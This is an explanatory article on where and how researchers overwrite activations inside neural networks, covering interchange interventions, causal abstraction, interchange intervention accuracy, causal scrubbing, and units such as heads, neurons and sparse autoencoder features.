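# Scalable Interpretability Sites: Choosing Where to Intervene Inside Neural Networks

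## What an intervention site is and why researchers intervene

An intervention site is a place inside a neural network where a researcher overwrites a value while the network is running, to find out what that value does. This is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside neural networks produce their behaviour. Most of the work is on language models, which predict how a text continues.

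Anyone who has a neural network's files can look up every number in it and repeat the arithmetic. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that these low-level facts account for everything the network does but don't show people the principles behind it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or merely on the mention of a demographic group. Both mechanisms could produce the same refusals on a given set of test questions, but the first is much more likely to work on new ones. To tell them apart, a researcher has to experiment on the model's internals.

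### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has its own way of splitting text. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with public weights, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then refines the vectors in a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an older model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, while Llama-3.1-405B has 126.

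Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. An activation is the vector that some part of the network computes on a given input. Examples are the residual stream after layer 20 at the fifth token and the output of a single component.

A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads move information between positions by reading from the residual streams of other tokens and writing a result into the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single number in one of these activation vectors.

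After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Normalising the logits gives the probabilities from which the model picks the next token.

In models that generate text, attention heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. A change at one position can therefore affect only later layers at that position and the positions after it.

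### What counts as a site

A site consists of a location and the part of the activation that the researcher replaces there. The location is specified by a layer and by a token position, a component such as an attention head, or both. The part may be the entire vector, one neuron, a group of neurons, or a subspace, meaning a set of directions that need not coincide with individual neurons. Two researchers working at the same layer and token are testing different sites if one replaces the whole vector and the other replaces only part of it.

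### One interchange intervention in three runs

The standard experiment copies a value from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Here the first is the source input, which supplies the replacement value, and the second is the base input, whose run the researcher alters. Both should have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

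1. In the source run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The researcher stores the activation at the chosen site.
2. In the base run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome".
3. In the patched base run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again. When the computation reaches the site, the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

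If the third run yields "Paris", the stored value was enough, in that context, to carry the source's answer. The site did not carry enough of what separates the two prompts if the run still yields "Rome". Lincroft and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with prompts ending in "is in the city of". At layer 20, they replaced the base prompt's residual stream at the last token of the landmark's name ("um") with the source's ("Tower"). The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris", although the prompt still named the Colosseum. They note that such a result does not show that the model holds the information only at that site, or that the site matters for any other pair of prompts.

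This operation is an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching and some call causal tracing. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, consider "interchange intervention" the most neutral name.

The Llama experiment used whole-state patching, the simplest form of the method, which replaces the entire vector at a location and requires no prior learning from data. The vector at "Tower" may encode the city, the country, the kind of building and anything else that distinguishes the two landmarks, and patching replaces all of it at once. Swaps can be informative only at sites between two extremes where the result is known in advance. At the first token, "The" in both prompts, attention heads cannot read later tokens, so the two activations are identical and swapping them changes nothing. At the final token after the last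 layer, a swap always reproduces the source's prediction, because the unembedding step uses only that vector.

The direction of the copy matters too. Copying Eiffel Tower values into the Colosseum run tests whether a site is sufficient to produce "Paris", while copying Colosseum values into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the site is necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show with a toy circuit that the two tests can give different results. If a component needs correct signals from both A and B, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one destroys it. If one correct signal is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, and corrupting only one does no harm.

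### Measuring the effect

A patched run often lands somewhere between the two original predictions, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two answers:

logit difference = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 stands for the base run and 1 for the source run:

effect = (patched difference − base difference) / (source difference − base difference)

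Suppose the difference is +4 in the source run, −4 in the base run and +2 after patching. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75.

Subtracting one score from the other removes influences unrelated to the question, such as a component that raises the scores of all city names equally. Probabilities are a less dependable measure because they respond unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because the base run begins with a high score for "Rome", and a patch that simply damages the model will lower that score and look like progress towards "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two scores separately.

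### Why reading a value is not enough

An easier way to look for information inside a network is to collect activations, label them with some property of the input, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains information about the property, but the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

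An experiment by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, shows the gap clearly. They studied how BERT, an early transformer, judges whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the inference, so if children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A simple algorithm solves the task by working out the relation between the two nouns and reversing it when "not" is present. The researchers asked whether BERT stores that relation somewhere and uses it, and they considered 36 candidate locations, three tokens in each of 12 layers.

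Probes recovered the relation with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 locations, so they were almost no help in finding where the network keeps the value it uses. The researchers then ran a limited number of random swaps at every location, chose the most promising location, and carried out about seven million interchange interventions there, one for each pair of examples in their dataset. BERT's answers changed as the algorithm predicted on several subsets of the data, the largest containing 98 of the 2,678 examples. Chance cannot explain subsets of that size, but they cover a small part of the task. A different search might have found a better result, since this one examined only one location in full and always swapped whole vectors.

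Even a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, may not reveal features that the network itself uses. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the hope that such simple probes would, but a recent experiment counts against assuming this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a linear probe for truthfulness to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer factual questions falsely. Using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, they ranked features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

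They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that only the probe favoured flipped 6%. On held-out data the gap was narrower, 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The features that only the probe favoured therefore had some effect, so a probe can still point a researcher in a useful direction, but it cannot settle which features the model depends on. This is one probe on one model, but the researchers would not have seen the difference without intervening.

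Overwriting a value supplies the missing evidence because it changes only that value, leaving the input and weights fixed. If the output then changes, the site influenced it. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of representation in which an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can sometimes be wrong. Standard probes provide evidence about only the first condition.

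### What to put in place of the original value

A researcher who overwrites an activation has to put something there. Four options are common.

| Replacement | Procedure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Set the activation to zeros | Zero has no special meaning to the network |
| Mean | Insert the average activation over a dataset | The average removes everything specific to the input |
| Noise | Disturb the input's token vectors at random, then restore the original activation at the site | Results depend on the amount of noise, and later layers may receive values unlike any they normally see |
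| Another input | Insert the activation from a run on a different prompt | The result concerns only what differs between the two prompts |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the last option in most situations, chiefly because it lets the researcher choose what to test. An activation in the Colosseum run reflects many facts, including that the text is in English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that it needs a location to complete it. Zeroing the activation disturbs all of these, whereas a source prompt can change one and hold the others fixed. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, an Italian translation of the original prompt changes the language, and "The Colosseum is in the country of" changes which fact the model has to recall. Values from real prompts also tend to keep the network closer to how it normally operates.

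The choice between noise and replacement prompts can change where a site appears to be. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual statements in GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which would suggest that the model recalls facts there. The peak was far less distinct with replacement prompts; noise made it two to five times higher. They suspect that noise disrupts some of the model's normal mechanisms. In a separate task, an early attention head in GPT-2 small that normally signals a repeated name largely stopped doing so under noise. They call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks on another model, replacement prompts gave the sharper peak.

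Using another input misses whatever the two prompts have in common. Swapping between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can expose components that handle the identity of the leader. It doesn't reveal a component that determines that the answer should be a country, because that component behaves the same way in both runs.

### Where the method came from

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Researchers were already interfering with networks to see what changed in the 1980s. Millière and Buckner recount that researchers then disabled units at random and found that performance tended to decline gradually. Mueller and colleagues date the first hints of the current wave of interventions on activations to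 2017 and 2018. Two papers from 2020 gave the approach its present form.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied causal mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The method measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rises to about 13.1. To find out how much of the change passes through a given neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it takes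 when the prompt contains "man". This is an interchange intervention, though they didn't call it that. Researchers can run the same prompt through a network as many times as they like, with and without an intervention, but a medical researcher can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

On sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them.

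The other paper, the BERT study by Geiger and colleagues, defined the interchange intervention under that name. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts developed the idea further by connecting it to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more detailed one.

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, while Geiger and colleagues tested whether the network gives the particular output that a proposed algorithm predicts. An introduction to their method from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network starts by adding the first two numbers and stores their sum at some site. For the base input 1, 3, 5 the stored sum is 4, and for the source input 4, 5, 6 it is 9. Copying the 9 into that site during the base run should give 9 + 5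 = 14. Neither input produces 14 on its own, so checking for that output is a fairly specific test of the proposed algorithm.

### The choices a researcher faces

An intervention experiment starts with a hypothesis about what the network computes and pairs of inputs for which that hypothesis predicts a definite result. The researcher then chooses whether to overwrite a whole vector, a group of its neurons, or a subspace. Whole vectors are few and easy to test, but they mix many kinds of information. Groups of neurons are more precise, but a vector of *n* neurons contains 2ⁿ possible groups. There are infinitely many subspaces, so researchers usually find them with gradient descent instead of testing them one by one.

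Researchers must also choose the unit's layer and token position. When the candidates are individual components, testing all of them takes at least one model run each, so in a large model researchers may have to estimate the effects first and test only the most promising candidates. There are several methods for each of these steps, and shared benchmarks offer some basis for choosing among them.

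When an intervention succeeds, the researcher has to ask whether overwriting itself created the effect, and which other explanations would have passed the same test. The compute needed for the search affects all of these decisions, most of all in the largest models, which have more candidate sites and need more compute for each run.

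## Stating a causal hypothesis and building the input pairs that test it

Before overwriting part of a network, a researcher has to predict what the network will do afterwards. A hypothesis like "the model carries the one when it adds" is too vague to give that prediction. Researchers make it precise by writing it as a small algorithm. They can then make the same change in the algorithm and in the network and compare the results.

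### Variables, mechanisms and an alignment

The algorithm takes the form of a high-level causal model. It has variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and mechanisms, which are rules that compute each variable from others. For adding two two-digit numbers as children learn to do it, the inputs are the four digits and the rules are:

- carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0
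- last digit of the answer = last digit of the sum of the ones digits
- leading part of the answer = sum of the tens digits + carry

A network that adds correctly might instead have memorised many of the sums, or it might estimate the total and work out the last digit separately.

To make the hypothesis testable, the researcher adds an alignment, which pairs each variable with a site. For example, the carry might correspond to two directions in the residual stream at the second number's token. Most of the network's values correspond to nothing in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment consists of three simplifications: ignoring some of the network's values, grouping others together, and treating many different settings of a group as one. The activation at the carry site may differ slightly for every pair of numbers, but under this hypothesis the only difference that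 matters is whether the activation stands for 0 or 1.

The researcher doesn't need to know in advance how the network represents a carry of 0 or 1. The algorithm gives a carry of 0 for 30 + 47, so whatever activation appears at the site during that sum counts as a 0. If two sums produce the same activation but the algorithm gives them different carries, the hypothesis fails for that site.

### The condition for causal abstraction

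For example, the base input could be 17 + 25 and the source input 30 + 47. In the base, 7 + 5 makes 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, 0 + 7 makes 7, so the carry is 0. Replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the tens digit to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and leaves the ones digit at 2, so the algorithm outputs 32.

The researcher then makes the matching interchange intervention at the aligned site in the network. If the site holds the carry and nothing else that matters, the network should also answer 32, which neither prompt would normally produce. An answer of 42 would mean that the swap didn't change the output, and 77 would suggest that the site holds the source's whole answer.

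Causal abstraction requires this agreement in general. Intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. In a notation adapted from Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, the condition is:

τ( N(b; site ← s) ) = H( τ(b); X ← τ(s) )

Here N is the network, H is the high-level causal model, b is the base and s is the source. X is the variable aligned with the site, and τ translates from the network's terms to the algorithm's. The arrow means that the site or variable takes the value it has when the input is s.

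An exact abstraction has to satisfy the condition for every intervention that the alignment covers, including those that change several variables at once. Geiger and colleagues checked every case for a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has one intermediate variable for each pair, recording whether its shapes match. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable. The network and the high-level model agreed on all of these, and on the 531,441 further combinations in which both variables are changed, each from its own source.

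Researchers also apply the theory outside AI, for example to weather and epidemics. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that in science the detailed model is usually only an approximation of a reality nobody can fully observe, whereas researchers know a neural network's computation exactly. A mismatch therefore counts against the hypothesis or the alignment, rather than the measurements of the network.

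### Interchange intervention accuracy

A language model has far too many possible prompts for a complete check, so researchers test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (number of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (number of pairs tested)

If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree. The formula uses only the algorithm's final output, so a program can replace the handwritten algorithm, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes.

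Because IIA is an average, a middling score can mean that the hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues found that theirs was right for only some inputs in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Their prompts described ten people doing things, in sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked who had filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the name by the position of the relevant sentence in the list.

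They swapped activations between prompts in both directions, and only 24% of the pairs behaved as predicted both ways. They then grouped inputs that could be successfully swapped with one another. The hypothesis worked mainly when the question concerned one of the first three people or the last one, and it failed in the middle of the list, a pattern that the overall average would have hidden. On new prompts, a rule that kept only those four positions raised IIA to 90%.

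### Pairs that separate rival hypotheses

An IIA score also depends on the choice of input pairs, because two hypotheses can predict the same output for a badly chosen pair. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question might first work out the position of the correct option and then look up the letter printed there. A researcher who finds an influential site needs to know whether it holds the position or the letter.

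Suppose the base question labels its four options K, T, R and M, and the second is correct, so the model answers T. The researcher can choose a source question in which the correct option is fourth, or the labels are P, W, J and S, or both.

| What differs in the source | Prediction if the site holds the position | Prediction if the site holds the letter | Output if the site does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
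| Position only | M | M | T |
| Letters only | T | W | T |
| Both | M | S | T |

If the two inputs differ only in the position of the correct answer, a swap gives the same output whether the site holds the position or the letter. If they differ only in the letters, swapping a site that holds the position leaves the output unchanged, as does swapping a site that has no effect on the answer. If they differ in both, these three kinds of site give three different outputs, so a single swap can tell them apart.

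Random pairs can inflate a site's score. In the addition example, two random sums have the same carry about half the time, and the algorithm then predicts no change. A site with no influence on the output would therefore score about 50%.

A researcher can avoid this by choosing pairs in which the carry always differs, such as 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source. The tens digits are the same, so the swap is less likely to disturb something else. Under the algorithm, the swap should change the answer from 92 to 82, so an inactive site fails the test. But 82 is also the source's answer, so a site that holds the entire answer passes too.

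Each kind of pair reveals a mistake that the other does not. In an equal mixture of the two, an inactive site would score about 25% and a site that copies the whole answer about 50%, so the baselines to beat are these scores rather than zero.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Like the vector at "Tower" in the Llama experiment, the vector at "Paris" may carry several related facts, such as the city's country, continent and language. A researcher who claims to have found the site for one fact should be able to change that fact and leave the others unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset built to test both requirements.

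It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each type has four to six attributes. The city attributes are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

To test a proposed site for "continent", the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the value at the site with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Tokyo sentence is a useful source because it doesn't prompt for any attribute, so the swap is unlikely to just copy over an "Asia" answer that the model had already prepared.

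Huang and colleagues turn the two demands into scores:

- Cause = the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the targeted attribute
- Iso = the share of swaps after which the model keeps the base's value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes
- Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Intervening at a site that has no effect would give a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1. Copying everything about Tokyo would give roughly the reverse. Both get about 0.5 on Disentangle, so a score slightly above 0.5 is weak evidence of separation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adopted the same design. In its example, a successful swap makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language.

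A perfect score may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, yet the test requires the model to place Paris in Japan while still placing it in Europe. If the model derives the continent from the country, changing the country at the intervention site will also change the continent. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be fully separable, and they treat evidence of this as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. When a score is low, the researcher still has to determine whether the model mixes the attributes or the method missed the right site.

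The choice of pairs matters here too. Li and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B to isolate a city's language, and its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. After grouping the inputs, they found clusters of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with IIA of around 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so a site that did nothing would also pass. Swaps between languages are more informative, and most of them failed.

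RAVEL also tests whether a site works on entities (such as cities) or prompt templates that were not used to find it. One setting uses half of the entities to find the site, a quarter to tune the method and a quarter for the final test. The other setting divides the prompt templates in the same way.

### Which inputs to keep and how to score them

Researchers usually drop inputs that the model gets wrong before intervening. If the model answers 43 for 17 + 25, a failed swap is little evidence of where it stores the carry. Li and colleagues drop such inputs to separate failures of the explanation from the model's failures at the task. Huang and colleagues add that methods might be biased in different ways on wrong answers, which would make comparisons unfair.

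If the test uses only inputs the model handles well, the result applies only to those inputs. When a model gets 60% of its sums right, a perfect IIA on those sums does not show how it produces its answers to the other 40%, and a user may care most about the errors. To explain the errors, a researcher needs a high-level model that makes the same mistakes.

Experimenters also have to decide how to compare outputs. IIA counts each answer as right or wrong, which works well when a single variable determines the answer but can miss real effects when several variables each have a small influence. For example, GPT-2 small can complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads signal which name appeared twice and where it appeared, and each signal shifts the gap between the two names' logits by a roughly constant amount. Reversing one signal may narrow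 the gap without changing the model's top choice, in which case IIA would show no effect.

In that case the high-level model can predict the logit difference, and the researcher measures the average squared error. This is more sensitive, but the researcher must first estimate the size of each shift from the network's behaviour, so some of the hypothesis's accuracy comes from fitting.

Geiger and colleagues treat all such scores as versions of one general measure. The researcher chooses how to compare two outputs, which interventions to sample, and how to combine the results. Researchers usually take the average, but they could instead take the largest disagreement, which would suit a case where a single failure is dangerous.

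### Causal scrubbing

Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test for a predicted change in the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead tests for no change, by replacing every activation that, according to the hypothesis, can be replaced without harm and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

Its authors illustrate the idea with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A records whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D records whether at least one of them is. The third number and another activation, C, supposedly don't matter. Suppose the input is 5, 6, 7. The hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement:

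1. A can take its value from the input 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also greater than 3.
2. C can take its value from any input at all.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making both kinds of replacement at every step. A single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs.

In the addition example, the researcher would replace the carry activation for 17 + 25 with the one from 28 + 36, which also has a carry of 1, and expect the answer to remain 42. As Geiger and colleagues observe, the researcher uses the high-level model only to choose suitable inputs and never intervenes on it. Scrubbing therefore doesn't test whether changing the carry to 0 would produce 32. It has the advantage of testing the whole hypothesis at once, including the claim that everything left out is irrelevant. A swap at one site doesn't test that claim because it leaves the rest of the network alone.

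Redwood Research tried the method on two small transformers. One classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Versions of the researchers' explanation preserved between 72% and 88% of its performance, and the most detailed version scored lowest. The other model had attention heads that continue repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" they favour "B". A simple account of those heads left out much of what they were doing and preserved only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by allowing the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and adding several other paths for information.

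A false explanation can still pass scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which one the network uses, and neither can interchange interventions on the same data. An incomplete explanation can also score too well. A model may rely on a rule of thumb and have other components that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, those components only reduce performance, so an explanation that omits them may overstate how much the rule contributes.

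*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs with known correct explanations. The method identified true hypotheses and measured how wrong the false ones were, but the tests also revealed limitations.

One of the original authors later called the score the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers, but thought the method's main contribution was showing that the explanations it tested were unimpressive. Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method. The author thought few others took it up, partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. A colleague replied that it had worked well on some small models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

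### Who chooses the variables

All these tests require someone to choose the variables first, and the theory of causation doesn't determine which ones to choose. Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty with the question "does obesity cause death?", which has no definite answer until someone specifies what would change a person's weight, how, and over what period. "Helpfulness" in a language model is just as ambiguous, since it could mean doing what the user asks, or doing so without creating legal risk for the company that runs the model. These are different variables, and a network might have a site for one and not the other. Critics conclude that the causal test depends on an earlier subjective judgement, and that more precise interventions cannot remove this dependence.

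The objection is correct about the order of the steps. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* concedes that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual causal structure. Using a sparse autoencoder to find the features doesn't avoid this problem, because someone chose its training data and built-in assumptions.

A chosen variable can still fail the test. The network will answer 32 only if something at the site plays the role of the carry, however natural that variable seems to the researcher. Interventions can also show that a variable is too specific. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the target changes from crimson to scarlet, the bird still pecks, so it would be misleading to say that it pecks because the target is crimson, and "red" is the better variable.

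Failed swaps can also point to a variable missing from the hypothesis. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula "(p and q) or r", where each letter stands for a simple comparison between two tokens. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one site in layer 7, it reached an IIA of about 0.78. They grouped the inputs and found that the hypothesis worked mostly where "p and q" was false. In those cases the answer equals r, so the site was probably representing r rather than the answer. They added "p and q" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and eventually recovered the whole formula. The result also ruled out "(p or r) and (q or r)", which gives the same answers through different intermediate variables.

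This only partly answers the objection, because the researchers had written the formula themselves and could easily recognise what distinguished the two groups of inputs. In an ordinary language model, a person would have to look through the groups and think of a suitable concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs someone to define the task and propose a first hypothesis.

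Researchers can also make the judgement easier to inspect by defining each variable in plain language, having people check a sample of inputs against the definition, and publishing the labelling instructions with the code. Someone with a different idea of "helpful" can then change the definition, relabel the inputs and rerun the swaps.

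## Choosing the unit: whole vectors, components, neurons or learned features

A correct hypothesis can fail its test if the researcher overwrites the wrong unit at a site. For example, if the carry occupies only part of a vector, swapping the whole vector may produce 77 instead of 32.

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues judge units by four criteria. A good unit uses little of the network, affects the behaviour under study without affecting much else, works across many inputs, and reflects what the network does rather than something the search method added. If the goal is to explain the model, people must also be able to understand the unit.

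The table gives the number of candidates at one token position in GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. A ten-token prompt has ten times as many candidates. The last row assumes a dictionary 64 times as wide as the vector, the ratio that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used on a smaller model.

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Cost of searching | Can people interpret it? | Sensible use |
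|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer output | 12 | One run each | Rarely | Narrowing a search, editing |
| Attention or MLP block output | 24 | One run each | Rarely | Narrowing a search, editing |
| Attention head | 144 | One run each | Sometimes | Tracing information between tokens |
| Neuron in a layer output | 9,216 | One run each | Sometimes | Small models, a first baseline |
| Group of neurons in one layer | 2⁷⁶⁸ − 1 per layer | Too many to test, so researchers learn a mask | Sometimes | Testing a hypothesis cheaply |
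| Direction or subspace | Infinite | Training for each location | Through the hypothesis | Testing a hypothesis precisely |
| SAE feature | 589,824 | Training for each layer, then one run per feature | Often | Exploring without a hypothesis |

Researchers can also use gradients to estimate the effects of all the neurons or SAE features at once, with some loss of accuracy.

### Layers, blocks and heads

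Everything after a layer is computed from that layer's output. If a researcher replaces the output at every token position with the source's values, the model gives exactly the source's answer, whichever layer is chosen, so the swap doesn't show how the model works. Replacing the vector at one position is more informative, but that vector still mixes many facts. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend whole layers mainly for narrowing a search, or for editing a model when the researcher only needs to know where to make the change.

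The output of an attention or MLP block is somewhat more specific. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the residual stream as a running sum:

output of the layer = input to the layer + attention output + MLP output

Swapping the layer's output replaces everything accumulated so far, while swapping one block's output replaces only what that block adds. The attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can also swap a single head.

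Attention heads are a natural choice for studying how information moves between tokens. Some specialise in grammatical relationships, and others in linking pronouns to the people they refer to. But a head's output is still a vector, and most heads do several unrelated jobs. Other heads may also compensate when a researcher disables one, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant.

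Researchers can also combine units of different sizes. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) started from attention heads that earlier work had linked to how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. They then looked for smaller features inside those heads' outputs.

### Why single neurons are often poor units

Neurons are practical to work with because they are already part of the network, so researchers don't need to train anything to find them, and because researchers can test them one by one. In a machine translation model, researchers found neurons that controlled the tense, gender or number of the words it produced, and confirmed this by changing the neurons' values.

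Most neurons are harder to describe. A single neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Swapping its value changes the model's information about all three, and someone looking only at the value cannot tell which of the three produced it.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A vector with only two neurons can illustrate this. Suppose it has to represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

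- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. If the network sets negative readings to zero, only A's reading remains, which is correct. But the first neuron has the value 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is present, so it responds to all three features.

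In this arrangement, features that are active together interfere with each other. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when only a few features are active at a time. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a network can fit many more directions than dimensions while keeping them nearly perpendicular, which reduces the interference.

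Using a group of neurons doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Here the only choices are the first neuron, the second, or both, and none isolates A. Groups are useful when a concept is spread over several neurons that do little else.

### Directions and subspaces

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.3 × neuron 2. In the example above, the direction (1, 0) belongs to A even though the first neuron is not specific to A.

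A featurizer is a function that re-expresses an activation in terms of such directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simple featurizer, finds the perpendicular directions along which a collection of activations varies most. For GPT-2 small, it gives at most 768 directions per location. This keeps the search small, but these directions cannot separate a larger number of overlapping features. PCA also ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may have little to do with the task.

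Some concepts need a subspace with more than one direction. Language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Replacing only one of the two coordinates could produce a point that corresponds to no day.

A researcher has to learn a direction's coefficients from data because they are not part of the original network. The result can depend on the training set-up and on chance. This training can also add structure that the network does not use.

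### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is suited to superposition because its dictionary contains many more directions than the activation has dimensions. The language model stays fixed while the SAE trains. In the basic version, it processes an activation x in four steps:

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b, multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per feature, and adds a second offset.
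2. It sets all negative results to zero. The remaining numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, show how strongly each feature is active.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction, v₁, v₂ and so on, and adds them up: x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b.
4. The difference between the original and this reconstruction is the reconstruction error: ε = x − x̂.

Training tries to make the following quantity small:

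loss = squared length of ε + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct activations well by using many features at once, but none of those features might mean anything to a person. A larger λ gives fewer active features but usually a larger reconstruction error.

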